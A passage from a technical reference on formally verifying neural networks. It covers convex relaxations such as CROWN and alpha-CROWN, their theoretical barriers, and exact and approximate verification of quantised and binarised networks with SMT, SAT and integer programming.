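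An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN instead chooses the slope for each neuron to keep the line close to the ReLU. The area between the two is α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2, which is smallest at α = 1 if u > −l and at α = 0 if u < −l. Zhang and colleagues report that adapting the slopes let them certify robustness against changes up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could. But the line with the smallest area for one neuron isn't always best for the whole network. In the ReLU pair, slopes of 0 and 1 give equal areas and both lead to a bound of 1, while Fast-Lin's slope gives 1/2.

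### Optimising the slopes

α-CROWN treats the slopes as numbers to optimise. As LeCates and Wu describe it, the method starts from CROWN's slopes and computes the output bound with a backward pass. It then calculates how the bound would change if each slope changed slightly, with the same software that computes gradients for training. It moves every slope a small step in the direction that tightens the bound, and sets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. Then it repeats the process. Every slope in the range gives a valid lower line, so the method can stop at any time and still have a sound bound.

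In the ReLU pair, the slope of the lower line for a2 affects the upper bound of y because a2 enters the output with a negative coefficient. A larger lower bound for a2 therefore gives a smaller upper bound for y. As α increases from 0, the upper bound falls from 1 to 1/2 at α = 1/2, then rises again. The lower bound of y depends instead on the lower line of neuron 1. In larger networks, the two output bounds can need different slopes for the same neuron, so Luna stores a separate slope for each bound.

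For fixed l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program, because the slopes are the free variables in Wong and Kolter's dual. α-CROWN can therefore match the triangle relaxation without a linear programming solver. It can also adjust the slopes in the passes that compute l and u, which makes the triangles smaller. LeCates and Wu point out that the two leading verifiers in the 2024 and 2025 competitions, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both use α-CROWN.

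The best bound so far on y in the ReLU pair is 1/2, which is too loose to prove that y is at most 1/4, even though y is always 0. Since y is the difference between the hidden neurons a1 and a2, the bound also measures how much of the value dependency a1 = a2 the relaxation preserves. The relaxation treats each neuron separately, so it guarantees only that a1 and a2 differ by at most 1/2.

### The single-neuron barrier

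Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that among methods that relax each activation function on its own, the tightest possible bound comes from using the convex hull for every neuron. For ReLU networks, this is the linear program with triangles. The limit applies to intervals, Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's bound.

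A verifier can't avoid the barrier by taking the dual of the exact problem instead of relaxing the network first and then taking the dual. Salman and colleagues proved that both approaches give the same best bound. Their proof covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the step function, which is closely related to Sign.

They then measured how much the barrier matters. For each network, they solved linear programs to bound every hidden neuron and then the output, which gives the tightest result the triangle allows. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table below shows some results for networks that classify handwritten digits and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The percentages are bounds on the robust error, the share of test images for which some permitted change leads to a wrong answer. The exact solver had a one-hour limit, so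 it sometimes gives only a range.

| Training | Largest change per pixel | Exact solver | Best single-neuron relaxation | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | at most 26.41% | at most 35.11% |
| On images altered by an attack | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | at most 61.59% | at most 71.34% |
| With Wong and Kolter's method | 0.1 | 14.45% | at most 17.24% | at most 18.32% |

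In the first row, the best relaxation is clearly better than Wong and Kolter's bound but still about twice the highest possible true value. The gap is much smaller in the third row, because training had already adapted the network to this kind of relaxation. Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier may matter little for such networks.

In a second experiment, they compared the largest change the relaxations could certify with the smallest change a strong attack needed. For digit classifiers trained in the ordinary way or on attacked images, the attack needed changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the relaxations could certify. Part of this gap may come from the attack, which doesn't always find the smallest change. These 2019 results cover relaxations used alone. Current verifiers also split neurons into cases, which removes the relaxation error at those neurons.

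Baader and colleagues later showed that the barrier cannot always be avoided by choosing a better network for the same function. The function max(x1, x2) is easy to bound over a box, because its largest value is at the corner where both inputs are largest. Yet no ReLU network that computes it has exact triangle bounds on every box. The obvious network is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), with a single ReLU. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives

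x2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2,

which can be as large as 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. So a relaxation can lose precision even with only one unstable neuron. Here it loses the connection between the neuron and x2, which the output also uses directly.

### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations compute the convex hull for a group of neurons together. In the ReLU pair, the group contains both neurons, and the real network produces only points with s1 = s2 and a1 = a2. Any weighted average of such points also satisfies a1 = a2, so the equation holds throughout the convex hull. The relaxation therefore gives y = 0 and proves the property. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) use the same network in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* to illustrate the difference between the two kinds of relaxation.

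The grouping helps only if the relaxation includes the relation between the pre-activations when it computes the hull. If it computed the hull for all pairs of s1 and s2 between −1 and 1 and added the equation s1 = s2 afterwards, the hull would be the two separate triangles combined, and the bound would be 1/2 again. A good multi-neuron relaxation therefore has to pass relations between neurons from layer to layer, as well as bounds for each neuron.

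Another approach relaxes one neuron at a time but considers all of its inputs instead of only their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) builds two verification algorithms on this idea and reports that the faster one beats the best possible algorithm under the barrier. The approach also solves the maximum example by adding the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which holds throughout the box and limits the output to 1. It doesn't help with the ReLU pair, because each neuron there has only one input.

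Semidefinite relaxations start from a different description of the ReLU, the conditions a ≥ 0, a ≥ s and a·(a − s) = 0. Together these are exact, but the last contains products of variables. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and requires the matrix of all these products to be positive semidefinite. In effect, the conditions have to hold only on average over a collection of assignments. Because the matrix includes products of different neurons, it can capture some interactions within a layer. Salman and colleagues note that neither this method nor the triangle relaxation is always tighter. Baader and colleagues note that the gain in tightness takes more computing time.

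The basic version also fails on the ReLU pair. One assignment has x = −1 and both activations at 0, and another has x = 1, a1 = 1 and a2 = 0. The second violates the condition for neuron 2, because a2 should be at least 1. But x and a2 both average 0 over the two assignments, so a2 ≥ s2 holds on average, as do the other conditions. The average of y is 1/2, so the relaxation cannot prove a bound below 1/2.

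### The universal barrier

Larger groups give tighter bounds, but Mao and colleagues proved that enlarging the groups does not give exact bounds for every network. They began with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the convex hull of each whole layer, however many neurons it has.

A small network adapted from their proof shows what goes wrong. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and

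a1 = ReLU(x + 1), a2 = ReLU(x), y = 2|a1 − 1| + 2|a2 − 1/2|.

Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), this is an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers. As x rises from −1 to 1, the point (a1, a2) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and then in another to (2, 1). The smallest value of y along this path is 1.

The convex hull of the path also contains the point (1, 1/2), halfway between its two ends. The network never reaches this point, but y would be 0 there. The relaxation of the second layer must include it, because it covers every point that the relaxation of the first layer allows. So even the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation cannot give a lower bound above 0. If we multiply the output weights by 1,000, the error grows from 1 to 1,000.

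A relaxation could treat several layers together. The convex hull of a whole network, including this one, would give the exact answer, but computing it is no easier than the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues therefore considered relaxations that cover any fixed fraction of the layers at a time, such as 99%. They prove that these fail too by separating the two parts of the network with layers that pass their values on unchanged, adding enough of them that no group of layers treated together can include both parts. The network still computes the same function, but the relaxation again allows the false point.

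More precisely, for any such relaxation, any convex input set bounded by linear inequalities and containing more than one point, and any size of error, the relaxation's error on some ReLU network is at least that large. Mao and colleagues also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

The theorem doesn't show how often such networks occur in practice, and the networks in the proof are artificial. It applies to relaxations made of linear constraints, so it doesn't directly cover semidefinite ones. The extension to other activation functions requires them to be continuous, which includes sigmoid and tanh but excludes Sign. A similar problem seems likely for binarised networks, because their hidden layers output only separate points, and a set of two or more separate points is never convex.

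### Restoring exact bounds

Mao and colleagues also found two ways around the barrier. One is to change the network without changing what it computes. If the true output always lies between m and n, we can add a last step that computes

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This leaves every actual output unchanged and cuts off any value outside the range. A relaxation that treats the two new ReLUs together keeps their difference between 0 and n − m, so its bounds for the new output are exactly m and n. However, building this step requires knowing m and n, which are the bounds we wanted to find. The result is still of theoretical interest because it implies that every continuous piecewise linear function has at least one ReLU network that a multi-neuron relaxation can bound exactly, while single-neuron relaxations cannot do this even for the maximum of two numbers.

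The other way is to divide the input set. If each part is convex and remains convex after every layer, the layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds for that part, and the verifier can combine the results. In the example above, cutting the input range at x = 0 is enough. On each half, the values of (a1, a2) lie on a single straight line, so the relaxation excludes the false point and gives the true minimum of 1.

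Exact verifiers based on splitting divide the problem in a similar way, but they usually apply single-neuron relaxations to the parts. Mao and colleagues proved that the multi-neuron relaxation never needs more parts in the worst case and sometimes needs far fewer. For a network that computes the largest of d inputs, splitting with DeepPoly bounds requires 2^(d−1) parts, which is more than 500,000 for 20 inputs. The multi-neuron relaxation is exact for this network without splitting. However, each of its bounds takes longer to compute.

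## Verifying networks with integer arithmetic

Reluplex, CROWN and the mixed-integer encoding treat a network as a function on real numbers. A quantised network computes with small integers and rounds its results in every layer, so an exact verifier has to model the rounding as well as the activation functions.

### The arithmetic of a quantised layer

A fixed-point format represents a real number by an integer. With F fractional bits, the integer n stands for n/2^F. If F = 4, 0.616 is multiplied by 16 to give 9.856, which rounds to 10, and 10 stands for 0.625. The total number of bits limits the range. Six unsigned bits cover the integers from 0 to 63, so with F = 4 the largest number is 63/16, or 3.9375.

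Suppose the inputs, weights and biases of a layer all have F fractional bits. Each neuron then works in four steps:

1. It multiplies every input by its weight and adds up the products. The sum has 2F fractional bits.
2. It divides the sum by 2^F and rounds the result to an integer, which leaves F fractional bits. Hardware can do this by shifting the sum F places to the right and dropping the last F bits, which always rounds down.
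3. It adds the bias.
4. It clips the result to the range from 0 to a maximum M.

As a formula, this is

a = clip(b + ⌊(w1x1 + … + wnxn) / 2^F⌋, 0, M),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Clipping at 0 does the job of the ReLU. Implementations differ in the details: some round to the nearest integer, and some add the bias before rounding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *QVIP*, with two layers and 4 fractional bits. For the inputs 0.616 and 0.114, the real-valued network returns about 0.499 and 0.640. The quantised one returns the integers 8 and 10, which stand for 0.5 and 0.625.

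The sum in step 1 needs a wider register than the numbers that go into it. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) note in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that 2k + log2(n) + 1 bits are always enough to sum n products of k-bit numbers. For 784 inputs of 8 bits, that is 27 bits, and hardware usually adds in 32-bit registers. The order of the additions doesn't affect the result in a register this wide, but it can in a narrower one that clips intermediate sums.

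### Why proofs about the real network do not carry over

Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, show the problem on a network with two hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(2x1 − 3x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4x2).

The property requires y to be at least 2.7 at the input (0.749, 0.498). In real arithmetic y is 2.745, so the property holds. With 6 fractional bits and rounding down, the inputs become 47/64 and 31/64, and y falls to about 2.69, which violates the property. Rounding to the nearest value instead gives inputs of 48/64 and 32/64, so y is 2.75 and the property holds. Whether the property holds therefore depends on the rounding rule as well as the number of bits.

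Using more bits does not always bring a quantised network's output closer to the exact output. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) show this in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* with a chain of three neurons that halves its input, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 3/2. For the input 3/2, the exact output is 3/8. The quantised chain also returns 3/8 with 3 fractional bits, but it returns 1/4 with 2 bits and 1/2 with 1 bit. A classifier with its decision boundary between 1/4 and 3/8 gives this input the same label with 1 or 3 fractional bits but a different label with 2. Giacobbe and colleagues extend the example to a network that is robust with 1 and 3 fractional bits but not with 2, and they also describe the reverse case.

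They then measured how often this matters on a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. They trained it with floating-point numbers, quantised it to between 6 and 10 bits, and tested its robustness to changes of one or two grey levels per pixel. For comparison, they ran Reluplex on the real-valued network. The percentages below cover the 244 images for which every check finished.

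| Total bits | Correct label | Robust | Robust in real arithmetic but not when quantised | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 18 min |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |
| Real-valued network | 94.7% | 91.4% | – | – |

Most of the 25.0% mismatch in the first row is lost accuracy, which ordinary testing would also reveal. A network doesn't count as robust at an image it mislabels, and the 6-bit network mislabels 26.6% of these images. Only another 3.7% are images that it labels correctly but where an attacker can change the answer.

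The real-valued and 10-bit networks differ in vulnerability on only two images, with each network vulnerable on one of them. Even when both are vulnerable, the same attack may not work on both. About 20% of the attacks found on the real-valued network failed on the 10-bit one.

In this experiment the share of robust images never fell as the number of bits rose, but some individual images were robust at 7 bits and open to attack at 9 and 10. Zhang and colleagues later found that robustness can improve greatly with more bits, even when accuracy hardly changes. They used networks trained with quantisation in mind, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues quantised theirs after training. Neither result justifies using a proof at one precision as a proof at another.

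### Bit-vectors and bit-blasting

Giacobbe and colleagues obtained the exact answers with an SMT solver for bit-vectors. Each variable in this theory is a fixed-length string of bits, and the operations are those of a processor, such as addition, multiplication, shifts and comparisons. The formula has three variables for each neuron, which hold the weighted sum, the shifted sum with the bias added, and the clipped result. It also includes the input set and the negated property, and it describes the computation bit for bit.

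The encoding can also handle properties that compare two runs. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores, put two copies of it into one formula, and required the two input students to differ only in gender. The largest possible gap between the two predictions was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits but 22 points at 6 bits. The average prediction error hardly changed, so ordinary testing would have missed the effect.

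Bit-vector solvers commonly use bit-blasting, which turns the formula into a purely Boolean one for a SAT solver. Every bit of every variable becomes a Boolean variable, and every operation becomes the circuit that computes it. Adding two n-bit numbers takes n one-bit adders, each passing a carry to the next. Multiplying them means adding up to n shifted copies of one number, one for each 1 in the other, so the number of one-bit adders grows with the square of n.

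A trained network's weights are constants, which makes the multiplications simpler. For instance, 6x is 4x + 2x. But the digit classifier has 52,544 weights, so adding up the products takes about 1.2 million one-bit adders if each running sum has 23 bits, the safe width for 6-bit numbers.

Rounding down needs no extra circuit, because a shift by a fixed number of places only relabels the bits. The formula must still encode the whole sum at full precision, because a carry from the dropped bits can change every bit above them. Rounding to the nearest integer requires another addition, and clipping requires comparisons.

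Rounding also removes the advantage Reluplex gets from having only two linear pieces per neuron. A neuron with a k-bit output can have up to 2^k flat steps, and Henzinger and colleagues point out that this makes linear programming methods very inefficient.

Giacobbe and colleagues reduced their running times by changing the order of the additions. Hardware adds the products one after another, and a formula that copies this contains a chain of 783 additions for each neuron in the first hidden layer. They repeatedly split each sum in half, which reduces the longest chain to 10 additions. The result is the same because the registers are wide enough. The solver Boolector handled all five precisions with the shorter chains. With the original ones, it needed a median of 3 hours and 25 minutes at 6 bits and exceeded the 16-hour limit at every higher precision. Z3, CVC4 and Yices 2 failed even at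 6 bits with both orderings.

On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, the method took a median of 3 hours and 39 minutes per image to check the 6-bit version, and every check at 7 bits or more timed out.

### Is the quantised problem harder in theory?

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. It includes all of NP and is probably larger, so the result suggests that quantised networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones, whose verification is NP-complete.

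The proof depends on how the problem is written down. The description gives the number of bits in each value as a binary number, so k + 1 digits are enough to specify values of 2^k bits. The property can also apply "and", "or" and "not" to whole strings, bit by bit.

These two features allow a small network to represent a formula such as "for every p there is a q that differs from p". To show that the formula is true, we need a value of q for each value of p. The network produces the fixed string 01, which lists the two values of p. Its input supplies a string for q, and the query requires the two strings to differ in both positions. The input 10 satisfies this by setting q to 1 when p is 0 and to 0 when p is 1. With k "for every" variables, the strings have 2^k bits, but the network that builds them by shifting and copying remains small. Deciding whether formulas of this type are true is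 a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, write that people often misunderstand this theorem. They proved that verification is NP-complete if the network is already quantised, even when the property refers to individual bits. The problem stays in NP because a counterexample is an input that can be checked by running the network. For fixed-point numbers, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete only if the property refers to individual bits and the width is given as a separate binary number. If the property is linear, the problem is NP-complete even when the width is given this way.

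Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the richer language for properties, but their results show that this language matters only when combined with a compactly written bit width. An ordinary robustness query about a 6-bit classifier has neither feature. Henzinger and colleagues offered their theorem to partly explain why tools for quantised networks lagged, but it doesn't apply to the networks in their experiments. The slow running times there are due more to the size of the formulas and the number of cases.

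### Three ways to shrink the formula

Henzinger and colleagues also made the bit-vector approach much faster. Their method first computes an interval for every neuron, using the actual quantised arithmetic. It then simplifies the formula in three ways:

- It removes the parts of the clipping function that a neuron can never reach. If a pre-activation is always between 0 and the maximum, for example, no clipping is necessary.
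- It gives each variable only as many bits as its interval requires.
- It reuses multiplications. If the formula already contains 3x, it can obtain 6x by shifting 3x one place to the left. This often works because low-precision weights have few possible values.

They tested a 6-bit digit classifier with the same layer sizes as before and compared their method with balanced sums alone, using the SAT solver CaDiCaL for both. When each pixel could change by 1 grey level, the share of checks solved rose from 92.9% to 100%. With changes of up to 4 levels, it rose from 1.0% to 55.7%. Among the checks that each method finished, the median time was about 560 times shorter. The paper's headline figure of three orders of magnitude comes from a comparison with an older SAT solver, Lingeling.

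Nearly all of the improvement came from the intervals and the first simplification, so here too an exact solver gets much of its speed from a relaxation. With all the changes, the method solved 318 problems. It solved 315 without the smaller variables, 316 without the reuse of multiplications, and only 88 without the simplified clipping. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the other two changes interfere with Boolector's quick local search, which runs before bit-blasting.

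### Other exact encodings

In 2020, Baranowski and colleagues defined an SMT theory in which fixed-point numbers are a basic type, so fixed-point arithmetic can be described without bit-vectors. According to Henzinger and colleagues, quantised networks are very natural to write in this theory, but it had only prototype solvers, which limited the size of the networks that could be verified.

Sena and colleagues start from the source code that runs the network. They write the input set as assumptions in the program and the property as an assertion, then use a software model checker to look for runs that violate the assertion. The code specifies how each operation rounds, so the same method works for fixed-point and floating-point implementations. The method replaces smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid with lookup tables, which most exact tools cannot do. Before calling an SMT solver,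 it adds interval bounds to the program and removes code that doesn't affect the property. They report results on 52 test cases and say they can verify networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour.

QVIP uses integer linear programming, a version of the mixed-integer approach in which every variable must be a whole number. Rounding fits this format well. To set r to the integer nearest to z, we can require r to be an integer with

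r − 1/2 ≤ z < r + 1/2.

The constraints allow exactly one integer for each z, so they describe rounding exactly, without adders or carries. QVIP treats the rounding and clipping of each neuron as one staircase function and encodes it with extra Boolean variables. The number of constraints is at most four times the number of neurons. Interval analysis again removes unnecessary cases, and the solver Gurobi does the search.

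Zhang and colleagues tested QVIP on 4- to 10-bit classifiers for digits and clothing. They report that it is about 100 times faster than the method of Henzinger and colleagues and the first to handle pixel changes of up to 30 grey levels. The networks were still small, with 858 to 894 neurons. If this includes the 784 pixels, as the count by Giacobbe and colleagues does, only 74 to 110 neurons did any computing. The real-valued networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified had up to a thousand times as many.

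More recent work has not removed this limit. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, still describe exact SMT and integer programming methods for quantised networks as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

### What happens when we relax the rounding

If r no longer has to be an integer, the constraints for rounding leave only a band, z − 1/2 ≤ r ≤ z + 1/2. This is a convex relaxation, and it can lose a value dependency in the same way as the triangle does in the ReLU pair. Take two neurons that round the same number z:

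r1 = round(z), r2 = round(z), y = r1 − r2.

The true value of y is always 0. The integer constraints preserve this because they force both neurons to take the same integer value. The band allows r1 = z + 1/2 and r2 = z − 1/2 at the same time, so it gives only −1 ≤ y ≤ 1.

Shrinking the input set helps less with rounding than with ReLUs. A ReLU's triangle shrinks with the range of s, but a rounding step keeps its full height of 1 however narrow the range of z is, as long as z can still cross a threshold. Splitting can restore exactness, but it may take one case for each possible output, or up to 256 for an 8-bit neuron, compared with two for a ReLU. With F fractional bits, an integer step of 1 changes the represented number by only 1/2^F, so the error at each neuron is small when F is large. If the neuron has only a single bit, however, one step covers its entire range.

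Relaxations of rounding help bound the difference between a network and its quantised version. If quantising the network changes no score by more than e, and the correct label leads every other label by more than 2e throughout the input set, quantisation cannot change the answer. A proof about the real-valued network then carries over to the quantised one.

*QEBVerif* (2022), by Zhang, Song and Sun, computes such bounds in two stages, which Debbas and colleagues describe. The first, differential reachability analysis, follows the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. If x and w are an input and a weight in the original network, and x′ and w′ are their quantised versions, then

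w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x.

The first term carries the error from the previous layer, and the second adds the error in the weight. This kind of analysis needs bounds only on the differences and the original values, and it can use intervals or linear expressions. If the result is too loose, QEBVerif's second stage refines it with mixed-integer programming.

Debbas and colleagues use zonotopes instead. A zonotope represents each value as a linear expression in shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. Two roundings of the same z become r1 = z + e1/2 and r2 = z + e2/2. In r1 − r2, the shared z cancels, as the shared x does in CROWN, but the two noise terms remain. Their method uses a single noise term for rounding and clipping together, and a slower version adds linear constraints to exclude impossible outputs.

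They compared this slower version with the symbolic form of QEBVerif's first stage on 10 of the ACAS Xu networks, quantised to 6, 8 and 10 bits. Every input set was a box around the same point. The table shows the average width of the bounds on the quantisation error, so smaller is better.

| Largest change to each input | Zonotopes with constraints | QEBVerif's symbolic first stage |
|---|---|---|
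| 3/256 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6/256 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13/256 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19/256 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26/256 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Both methods took less than 0.7 seconds on average at every size, far less than the exact solvers, but their bounds quickly become loose. With zonotopes, making the input range about nine times as wide makes the error bounds about 500 times as wide. Rounding seems to contribute little to this, because at 19/256 the zonotope bounds differed by less than 0.3% between 6, 8 and 10 bits. The method analyses the two networks separately, and each adds its own noise terms at its activation functions. Letting the networks share the noise terms of their inputs made almost no difference to the average width without constraints. Most of the looseness therefore probably comes from the activations, where the analysis loses the information that corresponding neurons in the two networks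 have nearly the same value.

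## Verifying binarised networks

Every hidden value in a binarised network is a single bit, so a verifier can describe each neuron in Boolean logic, which suits SAT solvers well. Binarisation makes convex relaxation harder, because the Sign activation jumps from its lowest value to its highest.

### From a neuron to clauses

Suppose a neuron has n inputs and an integer bias b, and all its inputs and weights are +1 or −1. If p inputs match their weights, the pre-activation is 2p − n + b. The neuron returns +1 when this is at least 0, that is, when p is at least k, where k is (n − b)/2 rounded up.

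If we write +1 as "true" and −1 as "false", an input with weight +1 matches when it is true, and an input with weight −1 matches when it is false. The neuron then becomes

h is true exactly when at least k of l1, …, ln are true,

where li is xi if the weight is +1 and "not xi" if it is −1. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) call this a conditional cardinality constraint. Trained BNNs often rescale the sum with real-valued parameters before applying Sign, a step called batch normalisation. This only moves the threshold or reverses the comparison, so the neuron still fits the same form.

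An ordinary SAT solver accepts only clauses, and encoding a neuron directly takes too many of them. When a neuron has 20 inputs and k = 10, the case where h is true needs 167,960 clauses, because every group of 11 literals must contain a true one. The case where h is false needs another 184,756, because every group of 10 must contain a false one.

Helper variables avoid this. Let c(i, j) mean "at least j of the first i literals are true". This holds if at least j of the first i − 1 are true, or if li is true and at least j − 1 of the earlier ones are. Four clauses express this rule, so the example needs at most 200 helper variables and about 800 clauses.

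In 2018, Narodytska and colleagues published a complete encoding of BNNs that translates neurons into cardinality constraints and then into clauses. According to Yang and colleagues, even compact encodings need a number of variables and clauses proportional to n for each neuron, and a network with only a few hundred neurons can easily produce millions of both.

### Can both hidden neurons output −1?

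The XOR network shows how such a formula captures a value dependency. Both hidden neurons have two inputs and no bias, so k = 1 and each constraint is a simple "or":

- h1 is true exactly when x1 is false or x2 is true.
- h2 is true exactly when x1 is true or x2 is false.

Each constraint becomes three clauses. To check whether both neurons can output −1, we add the statements "h1 is false" and "h2 is false". The clause "h1 or x1" then forces x1 to be true, while the clause "h2 or not x1" forces it to be false. The solver reaches this contradiction without guessing, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

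Neuron 1 outputs −1 only for the input (+1, −1), and neuron 2 only for (−1, +1), so they never both output −1. The sum h1 + h2 is therefore never negative, and the output neuron's pre-activation z = −(h1 + h2) never exceeds 0. The user only had to ask about the two hidden neurons, without telling the solver that their weights are opposite.

### Counting inside the solver

Jia and Rinard removed the need for helper variables in 2020. Their solver, MiniSatCS, stores each neuron as a single constraint and counts how many of its literals are true, false or still open. For a neuron with five inputs and k = 3, it applies these rules:

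- Once three literals are true, the output must be true. Once three are false, the output must be false.
- If the output is true and two literals are false, the other three must be true.
- If the output is false and two literals are true, the other three must be false.

The rest of the search proceeds as usual, by guessing, finding contradictions and learning clauses. Yang and colleagues credit this design with scaling to networks of thousands of neurons, although they also describe existing SAT-style methods as limited to toy networks with hundreds. Jia and Rinard also made verification faster by training sparser networks, in which each neuron has fewer connections and so a shorter constraint.

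Amir and colleagues took a different route in 2021 and added Sign to the SMT solver Marabou. Like a ReLU, Sign has two cases:

(s < 0 and h = −1) or (s ≥ 0 and h = +1).

This approach can handle networks that mix binarised and ordinary neurons, which a purely Boolean encoding cannot do directly.

BDD4BNN, also from 2021, builds a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one input bit at a time and ends in "true" or "false", with identical parts merged. Building the diagram can take exponential space, but a program can then count the inputs that lead to each answer by working upwards from the ends. The method can therefore report how many inputs violate a property, as well as whether any do.

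Yang and colleagues built on the counting approach of MiniSatCS. Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, learns shorter clauses, which rule out more combinations. If a neuron has k = 128 and its output is false although 200 of its literals are true, MiniSatCS puts all 200 into the conflict clause. CryptoMiniSat-BNN includes only 128, because any 128 of them are enough for a contradiction.

CryptoMiniSat-BNN, the new solver, and MiniSatCS both solved all 960 robustness problems, in which an attacker may flip a limited number of input bits. CryptoMiniSat-BNN took at most 75 seconds per problem, compared with 309 for MiniSatCS, and was about twice as fast on average.

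### Proofs and counts that a program can check

Verifiers can have bugs. In the regular track of the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues recorded five incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the verifier NeuralSAT and two for the verifier CORA. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but checking an "unsatisfiable" verdict requires a proof.

The proofs from CryptoMiniSat-BNN contain a special kind of step that derives a clause from one neuron's constraint. In the XOR network, the constraint of neuron 1 implies "h1 or x1" and that of neuron 2 implies "h2 or not x1". Together with "h1 is false" and "h2 is false", these two clauses give the contradiction. A separate program then checks every step. Yang and colleagues formally verified this checker down to its machine code.

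They tested the whole process on the 125 problems in the benchmark that have no counterexample. For comparison, they ran the same problems through CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver that takes clauses as input, and RoundingSat, which takes linear inequalities over bits. The time limit for solving each problem was 500 seconds.

| | CaDiCaL | RoundingSat | CryptoMiniSat-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 77 | 123 | 125 |
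| Solved, with the proof checked | 77 | 67 | 124 |
| Average solving time, with each timeout counted as 1,000 seconds | 478 s | 72 s | 16 s |

RoundingSat solved nearly every problem, but its checker finished only about half of the proofs in time. Native support for neurons therefore matters even more for checking than for solving. By running benchmarks through the checker, the developers also discovered that their own solver sometimes counted literals with the wrong sign, a bug that ordinary tests were unlikely to expose.

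The other 835 problems, 87% of the benchmark, have a counterexample. A yes-or-no answer is a poor measure of robustness if nearly every network can be fooled by some input, so Yang and colleagues also count the counterexamples. Their counter adds random parity constraints, each of which requires the number of true bits in a random group to be odd or even. Each constraint removes about half of the counterexamples. If 12 constraints leave 40 counterexamples, the estimate is 40 × 2^12, or 163,840.

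With the settings used, the estimate has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. The new counter produced a checked result for 827 of the 960 problems, each within 5,000 seconds. An earlier counter that works on clauses did so for only 41, mainly because its certificates must list every helper variable's value for each solution they record.

### Relaxing Sign

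The exact encoding proves that the two hidden neurons of the XOR network cannot both output −1. Whether a convex relaxation can prove this depends on how it treats Sign. The following calculation is original to this reference.

The relaxation keeps the linear equations s1 = −x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 − x2, so it knows that s2 = −s1. Each pre-activation lies between −2 and 2. If we treat this as a continuous range, the graph of Sign consists of two flat pieces with a jump at 0. The lower edge of its convex hull is

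h ≥ max(−1, s − 1).

When s1 = s2 = 0, both neurons can be −1, which gives z = 2. This is the largest value that two arbitrary bits could produce, so the relaxation has lost the dependency completely.

But the pre-activations are sums of two values of ±1, so they can only be −2, 0 or 2. The graph of Sign then has three points, (−2, −1), (0, +1) and (2, +1), and their convex hull is a triangle with the lower edge

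h ≥ s/2.

Adding the inequalities for the two neurons gives h1 + h2 ≥ (s1 + s2)/2 = 0, so z is at most 0, and this bound is exact. Both relaxations are convex and treat each neuron separately. They differ only in that the second uses the fact that s is a certain kind of integer.

Unfortunately, this advantage shrinks quickly as neurons get wider. Take two neurons with opposite weights, no bias and n inputs, where n is even. At least one of them always outputs +1, because their pre-activations are s and −s. The largest negative value of s is still −2, but the largest positive value is now n, so the lower edge of the hull becomes

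h ≥ 2(s + 2)/(n + 2) − 1.

If an output neuron computes z = −(h1 + h2) as before, the relaxation gives z ≤ 2 − 8/(n + 2). The true maximum is 0 for every n, but this bound rises from 0 at n = 2 to about 1.33 at n = 10 and about 1.92 at n = 100. A real BNN has many neurons with 100 inputs or more, so the XOR network is a favourable example for the relaxation.

### Inequalities for pairs of neurons

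Published integer-programming methods use the tighter of these two hulls from the start. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, give each neuron a switch d that is 1 if the neuron outputs +1 and 0 otherwise. For a neuron with an even number of inputs and no bias, their constraints amount to

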